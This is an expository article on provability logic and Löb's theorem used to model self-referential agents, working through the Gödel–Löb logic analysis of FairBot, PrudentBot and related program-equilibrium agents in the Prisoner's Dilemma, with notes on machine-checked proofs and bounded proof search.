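# Provability logic and probability as tools for modelling agents that reason about themselves

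## Proofs about proofs, and agents that read their own code

Provability logic is the branch of mathematical logic that studies what a formal theory can prove about its own proofs. It grew out of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931 and a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Some decision theorists and computer scientists now use it, alongside probability theory, to model self-referential agents, which must reason about their own reasoning.

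Two cases come up repeatedly. In the first, two programs play a game, and each receives the other's source code before it moves. Program A has to predict B, but B's move depends on what B predicts about A. If each tries to predict the other by running it, A runs B, which runs A, and so on, and neither ever moves. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) gives this infinite regress as the reason simulation doesn't work. In the second case, a program that acts only on what it can prove considers handing over to a successor, perhaps a faster version of itself, that will also act only on what it can prove. The program needs some assurance that the successor's proofs lead to true conclusions. If the two share the same axioms, trusting the successor's proofs amounts to the program trusting its own.

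One can often prove what a program will do without running it. This approach works far better than one would expect for the first difficulty, but it fails for the second in a way that one can state exactly. Löb's theorem explains both outcomes, and stating it requires a theory that can express facts about its own proofs.

### Coding proofs as numbers

Peano Arithmetic (PA) is the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. Its basic axioms fix how zero, successor, addition and multiplication behave. An induction scheme adds one axiom for every formula φ(x): if φ holds of 0, and holds of x + 1 whenever it holds of x, then it holds of every number. This gives infinitely many axioms, but a machine can still check whether a given sentence is one of them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* points out. A machine can also check proofs, because a proof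 is a finite list of formulas in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule.

PA's sentences are about numbers, so Gödel represented text as numbers. He assigned a number to every symbol, then coded each string of symbols, and each list of strings, as a single number. ⌜A⌝ denotes the code of the sentence A. Operations on text then become operations on numbers. For example, an arithmetical function takes the code of any sentence to the code of its negation. Since proof-checking is mechanical, there is also a formula Proof(p, n) that holds exactly when p codes a proof of the sentence with code n, and PA can prove or refute this formula for any two particular numbers. The sentence "there is a p such that Proof(p, ⌜A⌝)" therefore expresses in arithmetic that A has a proof. □A abbreviates this sentence.

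Programs can be expressed in arithmetic in the same way. The agents in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) reason in PA or an extension of it because arithmetic can represent any computable function, whatever language the programmer used. "Program X, given the text of program Y, returns C" can therefore be written as a sentence of PA.

Most mistakes in this subject start with confusing □A with the claim PA ⊢ A. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, distinguishes the two. PA ⊢ A is an assertion from outside the theory that a finite proof of A exists, while □A is a sentence inside the theory that can appear as a line in PA's own proofs. If a proof of A exists, PA can verify it, so PA ⊢ A implies PA ⊢ □A. If A has no proof, □A is false, but PA may be unable to prove this, since checking candidate proofs one at a time never rules out all of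 them.

A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. The sentence ¬□⊥ expresses the consistency of PA, where ⊥ is a fixed contradiction such as 0 = 1. Soundness is a stronger condition, and people who model agents usually assume it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) assumes it throughout, so when a program finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, the opponent does cooperate.

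### The diagonal lemma

A program that reasons about itself needs some way to refer to itself, and so does a sentence. The diagonal lemma provides one. For any formula F(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence D such that

PA ⊢ D ↔ F(⌜D⌝).

The proof, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* gives in full, rests on substituting a number into a formula:

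1. Let sub(n, n) be the function that takes the code n of a formula with one free variable, puts the numeral for n in place of that variable, and returns the code of the resulting sentence. The operation is mechanical, so PA can express it.
2. Let B(x) be the formula "F holds of sub(x, x)", and let k be the code of B(x).
3. Let D be the sentence B(k). It states that F holds of sub(k, k).
4. But sub(k, k) is the code of what results from putting k into B(x), and that is D. PA can carry out this calculation, so PA proves that D holds if and only if F holds of ⌜D⌝.

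The diagonal lemma makes D provably equivalent to F(⌜D⌝), but it does not give the two the same meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore advises caution with the phrase "says of itself", which textbooks often use to describe D as a sentence asserting that it has the property F. The equivalence is enough for modelling agents. The counterpart for programs is Kleene's recursion theorem, which lets a programmer write code that uses its own full text, a trick informally called quining.

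### Löb's theorem

Löb isolated three facts about □, now called the derivability conditions. For all sentences A and B:

1. If PA ⊢ A, then PA ⊢ □A.
2. PA ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
3. PA ⊢ □A → □□A.

The first condition is that if PA proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence has a proof, since it can verify the proof already found. The second is that PA proves that a proof of "A implies B" and a proof of A can be combined into a proof of B. The third is that PA can prove the first condition about itself, so it proves that if a sentence has a proof, then PA proves that it has one.

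Gödel had built a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability and shown that PA, if consistent, cannot prove it. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked whether PA can prove a sentence H equivalent to its own provability, so that PA ⊢ H ↔ □H. H could be provable and true, or unprovable and false, and the equivalence would hold either way. Löb answered Henkin's question by proving that if PA ⊢ □A → A, then PA ⊢ A, so H is provable. The proof here follows the sketch in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, slightly rearranged. Assume that PA ⊢ □A → A.

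1. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence B with PA ⊢ B ↔ (□B → A).
2. In particular PA ⊢ B → (□B → A), so by the first condition PA ⊢ □(B → (□B → A)).
3. Two uses of the second condition give PA ⊢ □B → (□□B → □A).
4. The third condition gives PA ⊢ □B → □□B.
5. Steps 3 and 4 together give PA ⊢ □B → □A.
6. By the assumption, PA ⊢ □A → A, so PA ⊢ □B → A.
7. The right-hand side of the equivalence in step 1 is exactly □B → A. Hence PA ⊢ B.
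8. By the first condition, PA ⊢ □B.
9. Steps 6 and 8 give PA ⊢ A.

Henkin's sentence is therefore provable and true. More generally, PA proves "if A is provable, then A" only when it proves A itself, even though the implication seems to be a harmless statement of confidence in PA.

Löb's theorem helps in the first of the two opening cases. FairBot is an agent that cooperates exactly when it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. When FairBot meets its own copy, the theorem yields a proof that they cooperate, even though each copy's decision seems to depend endlessly on the other's.

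Löb's theorem depends on the derivability conditions, and not every way of expressing provability satisfies them. J. Barkley Rosser defined a predicate that holds of a sentence when it has a proof and its negation has no proof with a smaller code. If PA is consistent, Rosser's predicate holds of exactly the same sentences as □. Yet PA can prove its own "consistency" when this is expressed with Rosser's predicate, which would be impossible if the predicate satisfied all three conditions. So a modeller whose agent searches for proofs of A and not-A in parallel, and stops at the first it finds, should check the conditions before relying on Löb's theorem.

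### What a theory cannot prove about itself

When A is ⊥, the implication □A → A becomes □⊥ → ⊥, which is logically equivalent to ¬□⊥, the sentence that expresses PA's consistency. So by Löb's theorem, if PA proves its own consistency, it proves a contradiction. The contrapositive is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. Formalized Formal Logic, a library for the proof assistant Lean, contains machine-checked proofs of both this theorem and the diagonal lemma.

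The limit shows up even in the simplest agents. DefectBot ignores its input and always defects. PA proves that DefectBot defects but, as Barasz and colleagues note, does not prove that PA has no proof of DefectBot cooperating. A contradiction implies everything, so proving that even one sentence is unprovable in PA would mean proving that PA is consistent. A stronger theory, PA+1, adds the axiom that PA is consistent and can therefore prove that PA has no proof of DefectBot cooperating. PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. Each new theory proves that the previous one is consistent but, if consistent itself, cannot prove its own consistency.

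The second theorem also yields a theory that is consistent and unsound. Take PA and add the false axiom □⊥, "PA is inconsistent". If this produced a contradiction, PA would prove ¬□⊥, which it cannot, so the new theory is consistent. Now consider a program that looks through PA's proofs one after another and halts when it finds a proof of 0 = 1. The new theory proves that the program halts. In fact it runs for ever. An agent that took the new theory's word for what other programs do would never run into a contradiction and would still be wrong. (For programs certain to halt, consistency suffices: PA can establish their output by plain calculation, and a consistent extension of PA cannot then prove a different one.)

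Suppose a program that reasons in PA wants to approve, in advance, a successor that will act on a sentence A once it has proved A in PA. The natural way to justify this is to prove □A → A for every A that the successor might prove. By Löb's theorem, the program can prove □A → A only for sentences that it can already prove itself, so it cannot give the general approval that would make delegation useful. Arbital's *Löb's theorem* points out that PA cannot prove □A → A for a false A, even though every sentence of that form is true on the ordinary understanding of arithmetic.

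By Alfred Tarski's theorem on the undefinability of truth, the infinitely many implications □A → A cannot be replaced with the single sentence "everything PA proves is true". That sentence would need a formula True(x) such that PA ⊢ True(⌜A⌝) ↔ A for every sentence A. Applying the diagonal lemma to ¬True(x) gives a sentence L with PA ⊢ L ↔ ¬True(⌜L⌝), which contradicts PA ⊢ True(⌜L⌝) ↔ L. So PA has no such formula if it is consistent, and neither does any other consistent theory with enough arithmetic. PA's soundness therefore has to be expressed in its own language through the implications taken one by one, which is possible because provability, unlike truth, is definable in arithmetic. Logicians call the whole collection of implications a reflection principle.

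### The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs

The standard test for agents that read each other is the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose, once and without seeing the other's choice, to cooperate (C) or to defect (D). With the payoffs 3, 2, 0 and −1, a player receives:

| Own move | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | −1 |
| Defect | 3 | 0 |

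A player scores one point more by defecting, whatever the other player does, so two players who both defect for this reason score 0 each, when they could have scored 2 each by cooperating.

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) has players submit programs instead of choosing moves directly. Each program receives the text of both programs and outputs its player's move. His example is two programmers deciding whether to open their disk space to each other. Write U₁(p, q) and U₂(p, q) for the payoffs to players 1 and 2 when player 1 submits p and player 2 submits q. The pair (p, q) is a program equilibrium if it is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs, meaning that no other program p′ gives U₁(p′, q) > U₁(p, q) and no other program q′ gives U₂(p, q′) > U₂(p, q). Every program has to return a move against every opponent, so Tennenholtz allows only programs without loops.

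A pair of DefectBots is still an equilibrium under these rules, but no longer the only one. A player can instead submit the program "if the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate; otherwise defect", which Barasz and colleagues named CliqueBot. Howard and McAfee had each described such a program before Tennenholtz. If both players submit it, the texts match and each receives 2. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ, the remaining CliqueBot defects, and the deviator gets at most 0. Neither player gains by changing, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of a game played only once. CliqueBot is also unexploitable: it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

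Tennenholtz's second theorem extends the method to every game of this kind. A player facing a defector can secure at most 0, so programs that punish any departure from an agreed text can sustain, as an equilibrium, every combination of possibly randomised strategies that gives each player at least 0. Equilibrium alone therefore does little to determine the outcome. For example, player 1 might always cooperate while player 2 cooperates half the time. Player 1 then averages ½ × 2 + ½ × (−1) = 0.5 and player 2 averages ½ × 2 + ½ × 3 = 2.5. Player 1 would get 2 if both always cooperated, but it cannot raise its payoff by changing its own program alone.

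CliqueBot's weakness is that it compares text and ignores behaviour. If someone adds a comment to one copy, or translates it into another language, the two programs will defect even though their programmers meant them to cooperate. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such agents to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". A programmer can attach a list of acceptable texts, but then a person has to decide in advance what belongs on it, and the program still cannot assess a program that isn't listed. FairBot improves on this by searching for proofs about what its opponent's code does. The logic GL, which captures what PA can prove about provability, makes the outcome of encounters between such agents computable.

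### Acting before the proof arrives

An agent that relies on proof can act only on whether it has found a proof. Critch and colleagues stress that an agent that has thought about a hypothesis for a while without reaching a conclusion still acts, even if only by waiting. What it should do often depends on how likely the hypothesis looks.

Suppose an agent faces an opponent whose code is a hundred thousand lines long and resembles a reformatted copy of the agent's own. Let E be the statement that the two programs compute the same function. Assume for simplicity that if E is true, both will make the same move, and that if E is false, the opponent will defect. The agent has neither proved nor refuted E, and gives it probability p. Defecting yields 0 either way. Cooperating yields 2 with probability p and −1 with probability 1 − p, which averages 3p − 1, so cooperating is better when p exceeds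 one third. FairBot's rule does not use p, so without a proof it defects whether p is 5 per cent or 95 per cent.

This agent faces logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about statements that logic already settles but the agent has not yet worked out. Levine presents it as the natural next question after FairBot, since an agent facing an unfamiliar program may need graded confidence well before any proof is available. Ordinary probability theory does not provide such graded confidence. It spreads probability over possible outcomes, and whatever follows logically from the agent's assumptions holds in every outcome that those assumptions allow. Every theorem must therefore have probability 1 from the start, and every refutable statement probability 0. If E has a proof that takes ten years to find, the theory still requires the agent to be certain of E today. It also requires that if A implies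 B, then B is at least as probable as A, even when nobody has noticed the implication. Probabilities that respect all such relations between statements are called coherent.

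## Writing an agent as a modal formula and computing what it does

FairBot's source code could run to thousands of lines, but its move depends on one fact: whether PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it. Write X(Y) for the sentence "X cooperates when it plays against Y". FairBot's behaviour then fits on one line:

FairBot(X) ↔ □X(FairBot).

The opponent's move may depend on what PA proves about FairBot, so working out the outcome of a match requires reasoning about proofs of statements about proofs. Gödel–Löb logic (GL) covers this kind of reasoning and leaves out the rest of arithmetic. Using GL, one can work out the standard matches by hand in a table with a few columns.

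### The language and rules of GL

GL's formulas contain letters p, q, … that stand for sentences, the constants ⊤ (true) and ⊥ (false), the usual connectives, and □, which one reads as "PA proves". GL has no numbers and no quantifiers. Perini Brogi (2023), in *Theorem provers within theorem provers*, a talk about putting the logic on a computer, gives these axioms and rules:

- all tautologies of propositional logic
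- □(A → B) → (□A → □B)
- □(□A → A) → □A
- from A → B and A, infer B
- from A, infer □A

The formula □(□A → A) → □A is Löb's theorem stated as an axiom. The derivability condition □A → □□A is not an axiom here because it follows from the other principles.

A translation of a GL formula into arithmetic replaces each letter with a sentence of PA and each □ with PA's provability formula. GL is sound under this translation, meaning that if GL proves a formula, PA proves every translation of it. Robert Solovay proved the converse in 1976. GL therefore contains every general law of provability that PA can establish and that a propositional language can state. *A primer on provability logic* notes that, as a result, one need not memorise the axioms. To show that GL proves a formula, it is enough to argue that PA proves every translation of it.

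If GL does not prove a formula with letters in it, PA fails to prove at least one translation of the formula, but it may still prove the one the modeller cares about. For example, GL does not prove □p → p, because PA does not prove □⊥ → ⊥. But PA does prove the translation in which p is 0 = 0. A formula without letters has only one translation, so GL proves the formula exactly when PA proves that translation. This applies to the calculations below, which end in formulas without letters.

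### Self-reference under a box

When FairBot plays a copy of itself, its rule becomes p ↔ □p, where p is the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". An equation with p on both sides can have no solution, like p ↔ ¬p, or many, like p ↔ p, which every sentence solves.

Neither problem can occur if every p on the right-hand side stands inside a box. Logicians then call the right-hand side modalized in p. The fixed-point theorem states that for any formula φ(p) modalized in p, there is a formula H, without p, such that GL ⊢ H ↔ φ(H), and that GL proves any two such solutions equivalent. Three examples:

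| Equation | Solution | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| p ↔ □p | ⊤ | Henkin's sentence is provable |
| p ↔ ¬□p | ¬□⊥ | Gödel's sentence is equivalent to the consistency of PA |
| p ↔ □¬p | □⊥ | A sentence equivalent to its own refutability is equivalent to the inconsistency of PA |

The theorem also covers systems of several equations, so it can handle a match between two different agents. *A primer on provability logic* notes that a computer program can find the solutions. Uniqueness also holds in arithmetic, so if PA proves that two sentences satisfy the same modalized equation, it also proves them equivalent. A programmer can therefore build FairBot's self-reference in different ways without changing the outcome.

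Barasz and colleagues use these facts to define a modal agent. An agent X is modal if there is a formula φ, with every letter inside a box, and a fixed list of simpler modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ, such that for every opponent Z

PA ⊢ X(Z) ↔ φ(Z(X), Z(Y₁), …, Z(Yₙ)).

So X's move depends only on what PA can prove about how Z behaves towards X and towards the listed agents. An agent with an empty list has rank 0, and an agent of rank k may list only agents of lower rank, which rules out circular definitions. FairBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot all have rank 0. CooperateBot cooperates unconditionally, so its formula is ⊤, and DefectBot's formula is ⊥.

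### Evaluating a match world by world

A second description of GL turns the fixed-point theorem into a calculation. It uses worlds numbered 0, 1, 2, …, and each sentence is true or false at each world. The connectives work as usual within a world, and □A is true at world n exactly when A is true at every lower-numbered world.

World 0 sees nothing, so every formula that starts with a box is true there, even □⊥. One can think of world 0 as the situation in which PA is inconsistent and proves everything. The formula □⊥ is false at every other world, and □□⊥ is true only at worlds 0 and 1. In general, ⊥ preceded by k boxes is true exactly at the worlds below k.

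Logicians usually evaluate formulas of GL on finite, branching arrangements of worlds. No world sees itself, and if one world sees a second and the second sees a third, the first also sees the third. The truth value of a formula without sentence letters at a world depends only on the length of the longest path down from that world, so a single chain of worlds is enough to evaluate it.

To evaluate a match:

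1. Write down each agent's formula and substitute the opponent. This gives one equation for the match in each direction, plus one for every match against a listed third agent.
2. Fill in world 0, where every box is true.
3. Fill in each further world from the worlds below it. This always works because every letter on the right-hand side stands inside a box, and a box depends only on lower worlds.
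4. Stop when two successive worlds agree on every boxed formula in the equations. All later worlds will be the same.
5. Read off the agent's move from the value that has now settled.

*Modal Combat for arbitrary games* explains why a match always settles. Once A is false at some world, □A is false at every higher world, so □A can change value only once, from true to false. If the equations contain k different boxed formulas, the values settle by world k.

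The settled value is the agent's real move because every formula without letters is equivalent in GL to some combination of □⊥, □□⊥, □□□⊥ and so on. If PA is sound, all of these are false, and each is also false at high enough worlds. The lower worlds show how much a theory must assume to prove the result. PA proves a formula without letters if and only if it is true at every world, and PA+n proves it if and only if it is true from world n on.

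With C for cooperation and D for defection, FairBot's matches come out as follows:

| FairBot against | Equation | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | p ↔ □p | C | C | C | C |
| DefectBot | p ↔ □⊥ | C | D | D | D |
| CooperateBot | p ↔ □⊤ | C | C | C | C |

FairBot cooperates with its copy at world 0 because every box is true there. World 1 sees only world 0, where both cooperate, so the box is true again, and the same happens at each further world. Mutual defection would also fit the informal description of FairBot, but it is excluded because FairBot defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. An agent with the opposite default, which defects exactly when it finds a proof that its opponent defects, defects against its copy at world 0 and therefore at every later world.

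Against DefectBot, FairBot cooperates at world 0, where the formula saying that PA proves DefectBot cooperates is true. It defects at every other world. PA+1 therefore proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot, but PA does not. Against CooperateBot, FairBot cooperates and gets 2, although it would have got 3 by defecting.

### PrudentBot and the stronger theory

Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to get those 3 points while still cooperating with FairBot's other partners. PrudentBot cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot and PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot. The check against DefectBot is meant to identify opponents that cooperate no matter what.

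PA+1 is PA with the additional axiom ¬□⊥, so it proves a sentence A exactly when PA proves ¬□⊥ → A. This makes it possible to write both searches with the same box:

PrudentBot(X) ↔ □X(PrudentBot) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DefectBot)).

To compute PrudentBot's move against FairBot, we first need FairBot's move against DefectBot, which the table above gives as C at world 0 and D at every higher world. The formula ¬□⊥ → ¬FairBot(DefectBot) is then true at world 0 because ¬□⊥ is false there, and at every higher world because FairBot defects. The check against DefectBot therefore succeeds at every world, which leaves two equations, p ↔ □q for PrudentBot and q ↔ □p for FairBot. Both agents play C at world 0 and at every higher world.

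Computing the match between PrudentBot and its copy requires PrudentBot's move against DefectBot. DefectBot never cooperates, so the formula for that move reduces to □⊥, which has the same values as FairBot's. The check therefore succeeds everywhere again, and the match reduces to p ↔ □p.

CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot at every world. The formula ¬□⊥ → ¬CooperateBot(DefectBot) is therefore true only at world 0, and its box is true at worlds 0 and 1. PrudentBot's move changes at world 2:

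| PrudentBot against | Check against DefectBot succeeds at | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | every world | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot | every world | C | C | C | C |
| CooperateBot | worlds 0 and 1 | C | C | D | D |
| DefectBot | every world | C | D | D | D |

PrudentBot thus defects against CooperateBot and earns 3, though it takes PA+2 to prove that it will.

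The check uses PA+1 because the simpler □¬X(DefectBot), a search in PA, would make PrudentBot defect against FairBot. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at world 0, which every other world sees, so the simpler check fails at every world except 0. The modified PrudentBot would defect against its own copy for the same reason. In terms of proofs, FairBot defects against DefectBot only because its search of PA's proofs finds nothing, and PA+1 can prove that the search finds nothing but PA cannot.

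PrudentBot needs a still stronger theory to cooperate with some opponents. One example is an agent that cooperates when PA proves that PA proves its opponent's cooperation, or X(Z) ↔ □□Z(X). This agent cooperates with its copy, and nobody can exploit it if PA is sound. But its value against DefectBot is □□⊥, which is C at worlds 0 and 1. PrudentBot's check excludes world 0 but not world 1, so it fails from world 2 on, and both agents defect. They would cooperate if PrudentBot ran its check in PA+2. The example comes from a comment on *Is there only one FairBot?*, a forum post about whether FairBot is the only rank-0 agent that is both unexploitable and cooperative with its copy. According to the comment, FairBot is the only such agent among formulas without nested boxes, but there are others if boxes can be nested.

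Barasz and colleagues remark that PrudentBot's check could use a much stronger theory than PA+1. PrudentBot would then cooperate with more opponents and be no less safe, because it would still cooperate only if it could prove that the opponent cooperates with it. It would also still defect against CooperateBot, though the defection would start at a later world.

### Why the results hold for differently written programs

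If PA is sound, both agents are unexploitable, since each cooperates only with a proof that its opponent cooperates.

Vladimir Slepnev first proved that two FairBots cooperate. His proof does not require them to have the same code, so they may be written in different programming languages.

1. By their definitions, PA ⊢ □B → A and PA ⊢ □A → B.
2. A proof of A ∧ B yields a proof of A and a proof of B, so PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
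3. Together these give PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ A ∧ B.

The two FairBots can cooperate even if they search for proofs in different theories. Barasz and colleagues give the example of one FairBot that searches in PA+1 and another that searches in PA plus the false axiom □⊥, which states that PA is inconsistent. The two theories contradict each other, but the agents still cooperate because the argument requires only that each theory contain PA.

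However, the FairBot with the false axiom is not safe. Suppose it meets an agent whose formula is □⊥, which cooperates only if PA is inconsistent and so defects. The unsound FairBot looks for a proof that this agent cooperates, and finds one immediately because the statement to be proved is its own axiom, □⊥. It cooperates and receives −1. So an agent's cooperation with another FairBot is no evidence that the agent's theory is sound.

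Barasz and colleagues prove two general results about robustness. The first is that how two modal agents act against each other depends only on their formulas. The second is that if PA proves that two opponents make the same move against everyone, a modal agent makes the same move against both. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it compares source code and so treats a reformatted copy of itself differently from an exact one. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* accordingly describes the tournament as one in which programs read a GL description of their opponent's behaviour instead of its code.

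Barasz and colleagues answer the objection that PrudentBot improves on FairBot only by taking advantage of a trusting opponent by saying that it is too tempting to think of these programs as people. They give the example of someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and infect others. The virus could in principle mutate into something much worse but doesn't, so it is formally a CooperateBot in a Prisoner's Dilemma with its host, yet nobody thinks the host owes it anything in return. They add that this would change if the virus could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly, or if people cared about viruses as much as about their friends, in which case the payoffs would no longer form a Prisoner's Dilemma.

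PrudentBot has to consider how its opponent would treat a third agent, because otherwise it could not tell a conditional cooperator from an unconditional one. Suppose X has rank 0, so that its formula refers only to the opponent's move against X, and suppose PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. Then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with X, just as it proves that CooperateBot does. X's formula therefore cannot distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot, so X cooperates with both.

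### No modal agent does best against everyone

No program is best in the sense of scoring at least as well as any other program against every opponent, because for any program X there is an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with everyone else. Admitting only modal agents excludes this opponent, which recognises X by its text, but Barasz and colleagues found three obstacles to identifying a best agent even among modal agents.

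Modal agents can punish and reward other agents. If two modal agents ever differ in their move against a modal opponent, some third modal agent cooperates with one of them and defects against the other. For example, TrollBot cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. An agent can gain TrollBot's cooperation only by letting DefectBot exploit it, so no agent can be unexploitable and also get the most out of every opponent.

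JustBot cooperates with X when PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, and it contains FairBot's code as a fixed reference. Its formula is therefore the same as FairBot's, and no modal agent can exploit it. But a program that cooperates with FairBot's exact code and defects against all others will exploit JustBot. A ranking based on matches among modal agents would place JustBot level with FairBot, even though, of the two, only FairBot is safe against programs in general.

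The last obstacle is a family of slow opponents, WaitFairBot_K. Write □ᴷ for K boxes in a row. Then

WaitFairBot_K(X) ↔ ¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → X(WaitFairBot_K)).

On the chain of worlds, WaitFairBot_K defects at worlds 0 to K against any opponent. After that, it cooperates only if the opponent has cooperated at every world from K on. Barasz and colleagues state that a modal agent that defects against DefectBot cannot reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot_K once K is large enough. They omit the proof for length, but there is a short one using the chain. Suppose the agent defects against DefectBot at every world from n on, and take K to be at least n. WaitFairBot_K and DefectBot both defect at every world up to K, so the agent makes the same moves against both up to that point and defects at world K. WaitFairBot_K therefore defects at every later world.

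Using a stronger theory raises the K at which this failure begins but never eliminates it. A FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+n cooperates with WaitFairBot_K when K < n and defects when K ≥ n. Every modal agent that defects against DefectBot has such a limit, because its formula has a fixed length.

Barasz and colleagues consider PrudentBot "good enough" for the modal agents one might expect to meet, since nobody would expect a TrollBot or a JustBot to arise naturally. They do not conclude that the search for a best agent is hopeless, but they leave open whether anyone can turn "good enough" into a definition of optimality.

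### What GL cannot express

GL cannot refer to the text of a program, the length of a proof or the time a search takes. FairBot as written here searches through infinitely many proofs, so a search that finds nothing never ends. The formula describes an idealised agent, and a runnable program needs a limit on its search.

GL also lacks quantifiers, which excludes some natural rules. Barasz and colleagues mention an agent that cooperates with Y when it can prove both that Y cooperates with it and that Y is unexploitable. "Unexploitable" is a claim about all possible opponents of Y, but a modal agent can check Y only against a fixed, finite list of opponents.

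Games other than the Prisoner's Dilemma require only a small extension. *Modal Combat for arbitrary games* gives an agent one formula for each available action and requires GL to prove that exactly one of them is true. Some games also require agents that can randomise. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, player 1 wins if the coins match, and player 2 wins if they differ. The players may choose at random which modal agent to submit, but the agents are deterministic. Because a modal agent's move settles after finitely many worlds, an opponent that always plays the winning reply to the move at the previous world will eventually beat it. A version of that opponent that stops adjusting after some world N is itself a modal agent, and with N large enough it beats any given finite set of modal agents. Any random choice of modal agent puts nearly all its probability on some finite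 set, so each player can reply to the other's choice with an agent that wins with probability as close to 1 as desired. The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium. If agents can randomise their moves, there is an equilibrium in which each shows heads half the time.

The same post shows that agents can use the lower worlds to send messages. Consider a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 10 and the cooperator gets 0. Player 1 chooses at random between two agents, one that plays C at world 0 and one that plays D. Player 2 chooses at random between two agents whose later moves depend on which of these they face. In each of the four pairings exactly one side exploits the other, so both players average 5, compared with 2 from mutual cooperation. These four agents alone are not in equilibrium,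 because player 2 could submit DefectBot and exploit both of player 1's agents. The post constructs an equilibrium that also gives each player 5, using infinite families of more elaborate agents. So two formulas that settle on the same move are not interchangeable when opponents can respond to their earlier moves.

A commenter on the post calls modal combat "increasingly deprecated" for reasons like these, and prefers to study decisions with logical inductors, which assign probabilities to sentences. This is a fair criticism of modal agents as models of good decisions. For the narrower task of finding out what follows from a rule about proofs, GL has the advantage that a machine can check every answer.

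### Checking the results by machine

An algorithm can decide whether GL proves a given formula. *A primer on provability logic* notes that this problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with input length. Matches between modal agents are much easier to compute, because the equations determine every letter and the table needs at most one more column than the number of boxed formulas. Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff wrote a program that computes these matches and used it to verify the examples in their paper.

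Proof assistants offer a stronger guarantee, because every result passes through a small core of logical rules. Marco Maggesi and Cosimo Perini Brogi formalised GL in the proof assistant HOL Light, whose core has ten primitive rules. In HOL Light, they proved that GL is sound and complete for the finite arrangements of worlds described above. Their decision procedure, GL_RULE, searches systematically for a proof of a given formula. As Perini Brogi explains, it returns either a HOL Light theorem stating that GL proves the formula, or a countermodel, an arrangement of worlds where the formula fails.

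To check a match this way, the modeller puts the agents' equations into the formula as assumptions. Write ⊡A for A ∧ □A. For two FairBots the question is whether GL proves

⊡(p ↔ □q) ∧ ⊡(q ↔ □p) → p.

The ⊡ is needed because without it the equations would be required to hold only at the world under consideration, not at the worlds below it. For example, the formula (p ↔ □q) ∧ (q ↔ □p) → p has a countermodel in which both agents defect at a world that sees another world where the equations fail.

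Results about defection need another precaution. PrudentBot's equation against CooperateBot simplifies to p ↔ □□⊥, and PrudentBot defects. But GL does not prove ⊡(p ↔ □□⊥) → ¬p, since p is true at worlds 0 and 1. A modeller who submits this formula will get a countermodel and may wrongly conclude that PrudentBot cooperates. The formula that GL proves includes the consistency of PA+1 among the assumptions:

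⊡(p ↔ □□⊥) ∧ ¬□□⊥ → ¬p.

When there is a countermodel, one should check whether adding ¬□⊥, ¬□□⊥ and so on as assumptions rules it out. If one of them does, the result is true but PA cannot prove it.

HOL Light's theorems about GL concern worlds, so the modeller still relies on the translation into PA to draw conclusions about programs. For Lean, the Formalized Formal Logic project's *Foundation* library includes arithmetic as well as modal and provability logic. The project's separate *ProvabilityLogic* package was at version 0.1.0 in July 2026, so it is likely to change.

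The closest tool for the agents themselves is ModalAgents, part of A. M. Berns's Lean 4 library *Formalized Agent Foundations* (2026). According to Duclaux and colleagues, it formalises the modal agents of Barasz and colleagues with unlimited proof search, so it has no notion of proof length.

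## Limiting the length of the proofs an agent may search

No computer can run a modal agent, because its search for a proof never ends if there is none to find. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, studies a version of FairBot whose search always ends. FairBotₖ checks every text of at most k characters for a proof that the opponent cooperates. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Critch counts characters instead of lines because a three-line proof may contain a line too long for any computer to store.

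FairBotₖ always halts, but for most interesting values of k its search would take too long to finish in practice. An alphabet of 50 characters allows about 10¹⁷⁰ texts of length 100. Researchers therefore prove what such agents do instead of running them.

Löb's theorem also fails if □ is replaced by □⟨k⟩, where □⟨k⟩A means "A has a proof of at most k symbols". When a sentence has no proof that short, PA can prove this by checking the finitely many candidates, although PA cannot prove of any sentence that it has no proof at all. So if PA is consistent, it proves ¬□⟨k⟩⊥ for each particular k, and therefore □⟨k⟩⊥ → ⊥, but it does not prove ⊥. Critch's version of the theorem avoids this by requiring a single proof that covers every k at once.

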